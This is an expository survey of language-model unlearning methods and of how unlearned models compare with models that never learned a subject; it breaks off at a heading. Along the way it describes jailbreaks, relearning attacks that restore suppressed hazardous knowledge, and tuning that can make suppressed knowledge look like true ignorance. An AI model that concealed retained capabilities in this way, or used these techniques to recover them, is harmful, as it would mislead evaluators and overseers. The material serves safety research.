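# Tuning Unlearned Language Models to Imitate Models That Never Learned

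## Unlearning and the problem of telling it from ignorance

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a large body of writing, the unwanted knowledge may be a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted novel. In AI safety, it is usually technical knowledge that could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a developer cannot delete a subject from them like a file. Unlearning methods instead train the model a little further, using a loss (a number that training tries to lower) meant to remove the unwanted knowledge.

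Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied it to hazardous knowledge. Developers usually guard against misuse of such knowledge by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge, though, and attackers find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. A model without the knowledge could not reveal it even after a successful jailbreak.

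The most direct way to get such a model is to leave the material out of the training data. The result is a never-learned model, the natural standard of comparison for unlearning. This approach is also expensive. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, judged it impractical to filter the data and repeat all of pretraining. Li and colleagues add that anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) may put the missing material back. A provider can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning, just before deploying the model.

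An unlearned model and one that never learned the material can give similar answers. But the unlearned model started from weights that held the material, and a wrong answer after unlearning does not show whether its weights still hold it.

Researchers often describe the goal of unlearning as imitation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, want the model to behave as if the unwanted examples had never been in its training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a strict version of this goal. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same probability distribution over models as retraining without the data. Approximate unlearning lets the two distributions differ up to some tolerance. Researchers can measure that difference in the weights or in behavior, and the choice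 matters because two models may answer alike while their weights differ.

### The objective and two common methods

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages on offensive computer security as the first and a collection of Wikipedia articles as the second. Most methods then fit one template, which Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, write as

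$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where θ stands for the weights and $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets. The forget loss $\ell_f$ pushes the knowledge out, the retain loss $\ell_r$ penalizes damage to everything else, and γ sets how much that damage counts. Without the retain term the task would be trivial. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question has, in a sense, forgotten very well.

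Gradient ascent, the oldest forget loss, raises the model's prediction error on a text, whereas ordinary training lowers it. Prediction error has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show with a small classifier that the updates stay about as large after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, so every further step does more damage. In their experiments with language models, general ability soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish.

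Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats each forget-set answer as an example of what not to say:

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to answer y after prompt x, $\pi_{\text{orig}}(y|x)$ is the same probability in the original model, β is a setting, and r is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{orig}}(y|x)$. The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start r is 1 and the factor is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 1, the factor falls to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, so NPO does little to lower its probability further.

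To see how far a model has moved, Zhang and colleagues use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions over outputs differ:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. It can be used to measure how far the unlearned model has moved from the original model and how close it is to its target, a model that never learned the material.

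Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU picks one layer, draws a random direction **u** once, and trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to a large multiple of **u**:

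$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token t, L the number of tokens and c the scale. The retain loss has the same form, with the original model's activations in place of $c\,\mathbf{u}$, so ordinary text should pass through unchanged. Training alters only three layers. When the forbidden subject comes up, the later layers receive large, meaningless activations that they can do little with. An earlier version steered the activations toward a "novice-like" direction. Li and colleagues found that the effect came from the size of the activations and that their direction hardly mattered, so they replaced the novice-like direction with a random vector.

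Neither loss includes the never-learned model. NPO measures distance from the original model's answers, and RMU pushes internal representations toward noise. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify NPO as suppression of outputs and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and argue that neither guarantees a match with a model that never saw the data.

### A low score and broken prose

The usual yardstick for such methods is the benchmark that Li and colleagues published alongside RMU. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions approximate hazardous knowledge by asking about its precursors and neighbors, which let the team publish them. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, they reported these scores, with MMLU, a broad academic exam for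 language models, as the check on general knowledge:

| Test (percent correct) | Original model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| WMDP, chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

Accuracy on the two target subjects falls most of the way to chance, while accuracy on the exam as a whole barely changes. The last two rows show that RMU also removed introductory material closely related to the target. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that stores the answer but cannot retrieve it will also score 25%. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures whether a capability is suppressed, not whether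 a model matches a retrained one. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still relies on the benchmark, with RMU and NPO as baselines.

A multiple-choice score also leaves out what the model writes. Chen and colleagues gave the same question from the hazardous-biology set to Yi-34B, a larger open model, and to a copy unlearned with RMU. The original replied in clear, organized prose, while the copy produced fragments of the question and then repeated the word "answer". On a harmless question about which of several techniques groups data by location, both models explained the options sensibly and chose the same one.

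Ignorance should not look like this. A model that has never read about some bacterium has still read a great deal of English, and one would expect it to guess, hedge or make a confident mistake in whole sentences. Grammar was never in the forget set. When the sentences fall apart on one subject and hold together on others, an examiner can conclude that somebody intervened, and can also see where. Chen and colleagues worry that the mere fact of the intervention is useful to an attacker, who can then concentrate on recovering knowledge from the models that have undergone unlearning and ignore the rest. (They also trained classifiers that pick out unlearned models from subtler signs.)

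The breakage can be measured with perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that each next token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from ten equally likely options. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, an old and small model, to score thousands of answers from the two versions of Yi-34B. The two versions' scores were clearly different on WMDP questions but indistinguishable on MMLU questions. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on forget-set prompts, which they call reverse perplexity because a second model scores the answers. Zephyr-7B's answers had a perplexity of 6.0 before RMU and 24.8 after.

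In the same experiments, RMU lowered the reverse perplexity of Llama-3-8B from 9.1 to 4.1, possibly because a word repeated many times is easy to predict. A low value is therefore weak evidence that the text makes sense, and somebody still has to read the answers.

NPO also leaves traces in a model's output. Zhang and colleagues found that it produced more readable text than gradient ascent when the task was to forget fictional authors. On WMDP, however, Chen and colleagues found that NPO models wrote worse even on prompts unrelated to the forget set.

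### Suppression and removal

Broken prose shows that a model has been altered, but it is little help in determining whether the knowledge was *suppressed* or *removed*. Suppressed knowledge no longer appears in ordinary answers but remains stored in the weights, so restoring it takes little effort. If the knowledge was removed, restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never learned it.

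Deeb and Roger define removal precisely, using a harmless fact as an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Developers could train a model and then unlearn this date, and developers in an imaginary world where the year was 1949 could do the same. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody who inspects the final weights should be able to tell which world they came from. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ must be zero, where Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so in practice researchers look at how hard it is to recover the fact.

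A *relearning test* trains the model a little further and measures how fast the missing knowledge returns. The test lacks a baseline, so if a fact comes back after a hundred steps, it may have been there all along, or it may just be easy to learn. Giving the same training to a model that never learned the fact would show which is true, but usually no such model exists. Some stronger attacks have a related problem, since they can make a model produce knowledge it never had, according to the survey *SoK* (2025).

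Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that don't help a model infer one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Any recovery on those 157 must come from information left in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on false answers. As a control, they used invented birthdays. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the retraining, not far above guessing.

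Applying RMU more strongly did not help either. Even when accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material, so RMU had mostly destroyed something other than its target.

Recovery shows that the knowledge was still there, but Deeb and Roger concede that a failure to recover it may only mean that the method hid each fact in a different place. Experiments on planted facts can also make unlearning look more thorough than it is on knowledge from pretraining. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%.

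Li and colleagues had seen signs of the problem in their own method, RMU. Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the unlearned model's WMDP score, although two other tests had suggested that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers applied to the model's activations did little better than chance, and an automated search for a jailbreak failed after 2,500 steps, when fewer than 50 had been enough on the original model. They acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They considered this tolerable for a company that keeps its weights private and can unlearn again before each release. It is a much more serious flaw in a model whose weights anyone can download. Later work has begun to treat resistance to relearning as a requirement. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests for it and argues that most methods overlook knowledge in the embeddings,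 the table that turns each token into numbers before the first layer.

The broken prose is a separate fault that a developer can train away on its own. Gandikota and colleagues do roughly this with Erasure of Language Memory, which trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would. Suppose this works, and a model that used to write broken prose now gives fluent, ignorant answers and still scores 25%. An examiner who sees only those answers has lost the one obvious sign of an intervention. Restoring the knowledge may now be harder, or it may be exactly as hard as before, in which case the extra training may have removed only the evidence.

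## How a model that never learned a subject behaves

An examiner can judge an imitation of a model that never learned a subject only by knowing how such a model really answers. Researchers who trained such models found that they often do better than many papers assume, and that they can use what they read about the missing subject. Those papers assume that the models score at chance and never come close to the correct answer.

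### Why the standard is a distribution

Yoon and colleagues write the condition for exact unlearning as an equation. Call the full training data D and the forget set F. Let Θ′ be the model that an unlearning procedure produces, and let $\Theta_R$ be a model trained from scratch on everything in D except F. Unlearning is exact if, for every choice of D and F,

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta')=\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

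where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the probability distribution over finished models.

Suppose a developer trains two models on D without F and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models will differ in almost all their weights and disagree on some questions, although neither has seen the forget set. If the definition required a match with one of these models, the other would fail it. The definition therefore requires unlearning to produce each possible model as often as retraining does.

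Large models rarely if ever reach this standard, so most work accepts an approximation. A common one comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta'\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R\in S]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[\Theta_R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta'\in S]+\delta$$

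When ε and δ are small, the two distributions must be close. Suppose S is the set of models that give 1948 as the year the World Health Organization was founded, and 20% of retrained models guess this correctly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the first inequality allows at most 22.2% of unlearned models to give the right year, and the second requires at least 18.0% to do so. A procedure whose models never said 1948 would violate the second inequality, because they would give the right year less often than models that had never seen the date.

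An examiner can apply the same comparison to behavior by fixing a set of prompts and a way of sampling answers, then comparing distributions over answers instead of weights. A developer can also train directly for this weaker kind of match. This method, called *oracle matching*, continues training until a model's outputs match those of a model that never learned the subject.

Nobody can check these inequalities directly on a large language model. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out that the guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of the model, which is far too expensive at this scale. They also cite a proof that in some settings an auditor cannot confirm unlearning even with a record of the whole training run.

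### Forget quality

The TOFU benchmark makes the comparison practical by using fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 of them, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned two small models on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method then has to remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because fine-tuning takes little compute, the researchers could also train a never-learned model, which received the same fine-tuning without those authors.

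They compare the two models through the *truth ratio*, which measures how plausible a model finds false answers relative to the true one:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat a\,|\,q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\,|\,q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here q is the question, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the true answer, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of five false answers in similar wording. The formula uses a paraphrase because a model may have memorized the exact sentence from its training. The exponent 1/|a|, where |a| is the number of tokens in an answer, keeps long answers from looking improbable just because of their length.

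Carmen Montenegro, one of the invented authors, writes historical fiction, and one of the false answers is that she writes romance. If the model gives the true answer an average probability of 0.8 per token and the false answers 0.4, the ratio of false to true is 0.5. A model with no preference has a ratio of 1.

Each model gets one truth ratio for every question in the forget set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two collections of ratios. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of questions whose ratio is at most x. The test finds the x at which the two models' shares differ most:

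$$D_{\text{KS}}=\sup_x\left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x)-F_{\text{never-learned}}(x)\right|$$

The test converts this gap into a p-value, called *forget quality*, which is the probability of a gap at least as large if both collections came from the same distribution. A high forget quality means that the test does not detect a difference between the unlearned model and the never-learned one.

Maini and colleagues checked that the measure works as expected. When they compared two different models that had learned about the same authors, the p-value on questions about those authors was 0.90. It was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when only one of the models had learned about the forget-set authors.

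None of the four unlearning methods tested came close to the standard without wrecking the model. With only two authors to forget, every method's forget quality stayed below 0.05, the usual threshold for saying that two distributions differ. With more authors, some methods reached high forget quality but left the models useless. One model began a sensible sentence about a writer's next book and then repeated the word "running".

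The failure with two authors is more serious than it looks, because two authors supply only 40 questions. The two curves must then differ by about 0.30 at some point for the p-value to fall below 0.05, while with 400 questions a gap of about 0.10 is enough. A high forget quality on a small forget set may therefore simply mean that the test was too weak to find the difference.

The test also compares only the overall spread of ratios, not which question produced which ratio, so a model could match the never-learned model's spread while knowing different facts. It uses a single never-learned model, although the definition requires a distribution. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows that *forget quality* also depends strongly on whether the examiner uses the original answer or a paraphrase.

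Still, the comparison guards against the mistake of treating a score of zero as the goal. Maini and colleagues also scored answers with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before any fine-tuning, when it could not have learned about any of the authors, and 0.98 afterward. A model that never learned the subject still gets some of the wording right because it can reuse words from the question and follow the usual form of such answers, so a method that pushes the score to zero has overshot.

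Yoon and colleagues make the same point about refusals, which can drive ROUGE toward zero while moving the model away from the retrained one. They complain that several later papers use TOFU but leave out the never-learned model. *KUDA* (2026), for instance, treats a truth ratio near 1 as success. A never-learned model need not score 1, since it may assign a true answer a higher or lower probability than the false ones for reasons unrelated to training on the author. *TULIP* (2026) compares against a never-learned model on TOFU, but on WMDP, where researchers usually don't have one, it treats accuracy near 25% as better unlearning.

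### Models trained on filtered text

Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are easier to unlearn than facts learned in pretraining. TOFU therefore provides little evidence about how a model behaves when a subject was missing from all of its pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text, first 500 billion from the web and then 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and instructions. One model was trained on all of the text. For the others, documents related to WMDP's biology questions were filtered out, and the models trained for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text to reach the same total. Because only the data differed, a difference in behavior can be attributed to the missing documents.

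To build the filter, the team had a language model extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the final mixture. The weak filter did the same to the web text, but in the final mixture it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones, so it dropped about 5% of the mixture.

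These models are only approximately "never-learned". On labeled test documents, the blocklist caught about 98% of the target papers, so a little of the material probably got through. Only 44 to 58% of what it flagged was on the subject, depending on the test set, so the strong filter also removed a lot of harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with *circuit breaking*, which suppresses a subject after training. It adds small trainable matrices at six layers of the model and trains them so that text on the forbidden subject produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations for ordinary text stay the same. Like RMU, it disrupts the model's processing when the subject comes up. The researchers also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations to bring the knowledge back and trains the model to withstand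 those perturbations.

They tested the models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test the model sees the question and four options. In the cloze test it sees only the question, and the examiner works out how probable the model finds each answer on its own, adjusts for length and takes the most probable one. Chance is 25% in both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. (Multiple-choice scores for the same model vary by less than one point between tables in the paper.)

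| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| The 405 questions with shortcuts | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Cloze, 1,076 questions | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |

On the cloze test, filtering removed most of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, with little loss of general knowledge. But the filtered models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions, even after the team removed the easiest ones to guess. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores further than filtering did, but was less effective on the cloze test. Someone looking only at the multiple-choice scores would conclude that the circuit-broken models knew less than models that had barely seen the subject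 in training.

Lack of practice with multiple choice does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. The filter might have removed so many exam-like documents that the models were unused to the format. To test this, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 general multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them remained.

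The drop in cloze accuracy from 36% to chance is a smaller change than it may seem, because the test is hard even for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B, a much better-trained model, got 64.6% on the 868 questions but only 46.3% on cloze.

#### Reading about the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues showed the difference between ignorance and suppression most clearly when they gave models the text containing the answer. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. In a companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the team writes that the filtered models performed nearly at chance without the abstract and near the unfiltered model with it. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract.

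A person who has never studied a topic can usually still look up a fact and repeat it. If a model can't find an answer in a paragraph it has just read, its problem is something other than missing knowledge. The filtered models lacked the facts but kept the general ability to read scientific prose. Circuit breaking interferes with that ability whenever the subject comes up.

This is a drawback for safety, because an ignorant model with a search tool can still help someone who asks about a dangerous subject, while a circuit-broken model may not. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend using ignorance and circuit-breaking together, though none of their models withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt.

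#### Retraining

Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Unrelated text cannot teach a model virology, so circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights.

They then trained the models on the subject itself, for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the papers that the WMDP questions draw on. This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models improved, as expected of models learning the subject for the first time, but they remained below the unfiltered model. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a small part of this training. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

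Relearning tests usually lack a baseline. This experiment supplies one by estimating how much training a model needs to learn the subject when its earlier training included almost none of it. O'Brien and colleagues don't present the estimate as a high barrier. They concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run many more, and that good training data may be harder to get than computing time.

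Two later papers make the baseline less firm. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, report that on these same models the gap can vanish or even reverse when the weights are represented differently, even though the answers stay the same. How hard it is to relearn a subject therefore depends partly on the form of the weights, not only on missing knowledge. In *DETER* (2026), models in which a subject had been suppressed during pretraining needed about 1.8 to 3 times as many fine-tuning tokens as filtered models did, so a model can be more resistant than one that never learned the subject. A model that is much more resistant may be safer, but it is not a faithful imitation.

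### When a score at chance is too low

The 405 "shortcut" questions in the table are the WMDP biology questions that three large language models all answered correctly when O'Brien and colleagues showed them only the four options. Across all the questions, the models chose correctly 50 to 55% of the time, and always picking the longest option scores 46%. The team kept the remaining 868 questions as a fairer test.

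Someone who knows no biology can therefore score 46% on the full set by following this rule. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the biology questions after RMU, about 15 points lower. The filtered models, which never learned the subject, scored about 40%. They are different models from Zephyr, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it puts the goal of 25% in doubt. A model may fall to 25% because unlearning also removed its ability to use clues in the options.

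Now take the 868 questions without the easiest shortcuts, and assume that a never-learned model would answer 35% of them correctly, about what the filtered models managed. If the questions are independent, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times0.65}{868}}\approx0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. An unlearned model that scores 25% is 10 points lower, which is about six standard errors. In numbers of questions, it gets 217 right when a never-learned model would get about 304. Luck with the questions will almost never produce a gap of this size. The unlearned model passes the usual test perfectly, and an examiner who has the right baseline can still see that something is off.

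That calculation covers only chance variation from the questions. Models trained with different seeds or filters will also vary, so the definition's requirement of a distribution matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models with different combinations of the two filters. On the 868 questions they scored between 34.0 and 36.8%, so a score of 25% is well outside the range. But four models are a small sample, and all four have the same size and nearly the same training data. A full run took about five days on 128 processors. At that rate, training the competition's 500 copies would have occupied the cluster for almost seven years.

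The 35% baseline does not apply to every test. On the cloze questions, where the model cannot compare options, the filtered models scored 24.4% and 26.8%, so a score of 25% would be normal for a model that never learned the subject. A larger model that knows more general biology might score above 35% on the multiple-choice questions without having seen any of the target papers. An examiner therefore needs a baseline specific to the model and the test.

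### Four things called ignorance

The word "ignorance" covers several kinds of behavior, and a model that never learned a subject can show all of them on different questions.

Guessing at chance is the behavior that benchmarks test for. A model does this only if it has no useful clue from the subject, a related subject or the wording of the options. The filtered models came close to chance on cloze questions but not on multiple-choice questions.

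A model that never learned a subject can also give fluent wrong answers. Asked what Carmen Montenegro writes, it might answer in a good sentence that she writes romance. It makes such mistakes because it lacks the facts, though they are easy to confuse with the effect of training on falsehoods, which can also teach a model a good deal about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology papers into the last stage of training, expecting them to make the filtered models even more ignorant. The papers did little to increase the models' ignorance and often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary of biology to exploit clues in the questions, and that rewriting papers one at a time did not give the models a coherent set of wrong beliefs.

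A model may also say that it doesn't know. One method that Maini and colleagues tested trains a model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer." A model may give this reply while it still assigns the true answer a much higher probability than the false ones, and the truth ratio can detect this. Yoon and colleagues classify such training as refusal rather than unlearning. Whether a model that never learned the subject would say it doesn't know depends largely on how its developers trained it to talk. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no separate chatbot training, so they offer little evidence about this.

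The last kind, partial inference, is the hardest to fake. GPT-4 generated the fictional authors in TOFU, with names that suit their birthplace, gender and year of birth. A model that was never trained on Carmen Montenegro can still guess from her name that she is a woman, and perhaps that she comes from a Spanish-speaking country, so it would be odd if an unlearned model could not. In an experiment with models that process images as well as text, retrained models still answered 77 to 85% of the questions about the data left out of their training.

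Inference of this kind also makes it unclear what unlearning should remove. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who has trained a model on mathematical reasoning data without permission and must now unlearn it. If the model still solves hard problems afterward, the unauthorized data may still be influencing it, or the rest of the data may have been enough to teach it that ability. The answer depends on what a model retrained without the unauthorized data can do, so a developer who has no such model must guess how much the unlearned one should know.

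## How unlearning is tuned to give plausible answers

A developer who wants an unlearned model to answer plausibly must first decide what a plausible answer is. The ideal target would be the answers of a never-learned model, but developers turn to unlearning because they don't have such a model. They instead train toward a substitute, such as ordinary prose with the names changed, an error rate that looks normal, a polite statement of ignorance, or the original model's imitation of a novice. These targets usually give more natural answers than gradient ascent does, but some are much closer than others to what a never-learned model would say.

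### Generic continuations

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B, a small chat model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels, so that it would approximate a model trained on everything except those books. Their method took about one hour of processor time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for pretraining the original model.

"Who's Harry Potter?" uses two examples to explain why gradient ascent was unsuitable. The first is "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is Harry.'" If training penalizes the model for predicting the last word, the model unlearns how people introduce themselves, which has nothing to do with the novels. Most words in a novel similarly depend on general knowledge of language. The second example, "Harry Potter's two best friends are", does require knowledge of the novels. The original model gives nearly all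 the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so penalizing "Ron" mostly shifts probability to "Hermione", another answer from the novels.

Eldan and Russinovich therefore wanted to replace each token with the one a model not trained on the books would have predicted. They call this the generic prediction and estimate it in two ways.

For one estimate, they train the original model further on the books. The resulting "reinforced" model brings up Harry Potter at the slightest opportunity, so any token that it favors more than the original does is probably tied to the books. They compare the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

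$$g=b-\alpha\max(0,\;r-b)$$

For each token, b is the logit in the original model, r the logit in the reinforced model and g the generic logit. The maximum sets negative differences to zero, so only increases affect the generic logit. The researchers set α to 5. In an invented example, the logit of "Ron" rises from 10 in the original model to 12 in the reinforced one, while that of "Tom" falls from 6 to 5. The generic logit of "Ron" is then 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 and that of "Tom" stays at 6, so "Tom" becomes the new label.

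The formula fails when further training does not change the right answer's logit. The original model may already assign nearly all the probability to "Ron". Or the reinforced model, which has learned more of the plot, may shift toward "Hermione", in which case the formula penalizes "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" as the most likely answer.

The other estimate deals with these cases by changing the names. GPT-4 went through passages from the books and listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to them, each with a neutral substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". The researchers replace these expressions in a passage, run the original model on the translated version, and use its predictions as labels for the untranslated one. The model learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would continue a sentence about some boy called Jon. This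 would also teach it that Harry introduces himself as Jon, so the researchers left repeated names out of the loss. In the full method, the logits for the translated passage replace b in the formula.

Training on these labels took about 150 steps. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero, while that of "the" had risen from 9% to 57%. A familiarity score, based on GPT-4's grading of 300 completions, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability fell slightly, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropping from 57.7% to 55.7%. Neither estimate worked as well alone. With only the reinforced model, the unlearned model could still name Harry's friends. With only the name changes, reaching the same familiarity score reduced general ability more.

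The new answers are fluent, but some are very odd. Harry Potter is now "a British actor, writer, and director", and his best friends are "a talking cat and a dragon". *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) quotes an answer in which the published model denies that any book series called "Harry Potter" exists. A model trained on everything except the novels would have learned about Harry Potter from newspapers and encyclopedias, which mention him often. Eldan and Russinovich had added a million tokens of artificial blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries to the forget set, and they acknowledge that the method may remove more than the books. They also list some leaks, such as the model still supplying the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents. They note that none of the leaks required having read the novels, so by their own stated goal, such leaks may be more faithful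 than the invented answers.

Later tests found that the model retained much more about Harry Potter than the leaks had suggested. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian elicit facts about Harry Potter very easily. When Gandikota and colleagues gave the published model a four-option quiz on the novels, it got 58.6% right, compared with 66.4% for the original. Its prose was as fluent as the original's. So the method had changed how the model continues a sentence about Harry Potter much more than its ability to recognize correct answers. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that completion-based tests could miss such knowledge, and they released the model so that others could look for it.

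They also doubted that the technique would work on nonfiction. A fantasy novel has hundreds of invented names to replace, while a textbook consists mostly of ideas in ordinary words.

### An error rate that looks natural

Unlearning can also go too far, which defeats its purpose when the goal is privacy. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in image classifiers. If a classifier misclassifies certain pictures unusually often, an outsider can infer that someone asked for them to be deleted.

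Their method, SCRUB, starts with a copy of the original model and trains it to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree on the forget set:

$$\min_\theta\; a\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}[d(x)]+b\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}[\ell(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}[d(x)]$$

The term d(x) is the KL divergence between the original's predictions and the copy's, ℓ is the ordinary prediction error, and a and b are weights. The last term pushes the error on the forget set as high as possible. That suits a developer who wants to remove a bias, since the model should never repeat the biased label, but not someone who wants to hide a deletion.

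For that purpose, Kurmanji and colleagues add a rewind step. They save a copy of the model after every pass through the data. After unlearning, they test the final model on pictures it never trained on, of the same kind as those in the forget set. Its error on these pictures approximates how often a model that never learned the deleted pictures would misclassify them. They then pick the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to this figure.

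In one experiment, they unlearned 100 pictures from a single class and let an attacker guess whether a given picture had been unlearned or was new to the model. Guessing blindly succeeds half the time. The attacker was right in 65.3% of cases on the original model, 78.0% after SCRUB, 58.7% after the rewind, and 54.0% on a retrained model. Unlearning at full strength had thus made the deleted pictures *easier* to pick out than no unlearning at all. (In the other three settings reported alongside this one, the final model's error was already low enough and no rewind took place.)

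Rewinding matches only the error rate, though, and two models with the same error rate may fail on different pictures. The saved copy comes from earlier in the process, so it may retain more of the deleted data than the final model does. To use rewinding on a language model, a developer would also need new questions on the same subject whose answers appeared nowhere in pretraining, which is hard to guarantee when the training text comes from the whole web.

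### Stated ignorance and alternative answers

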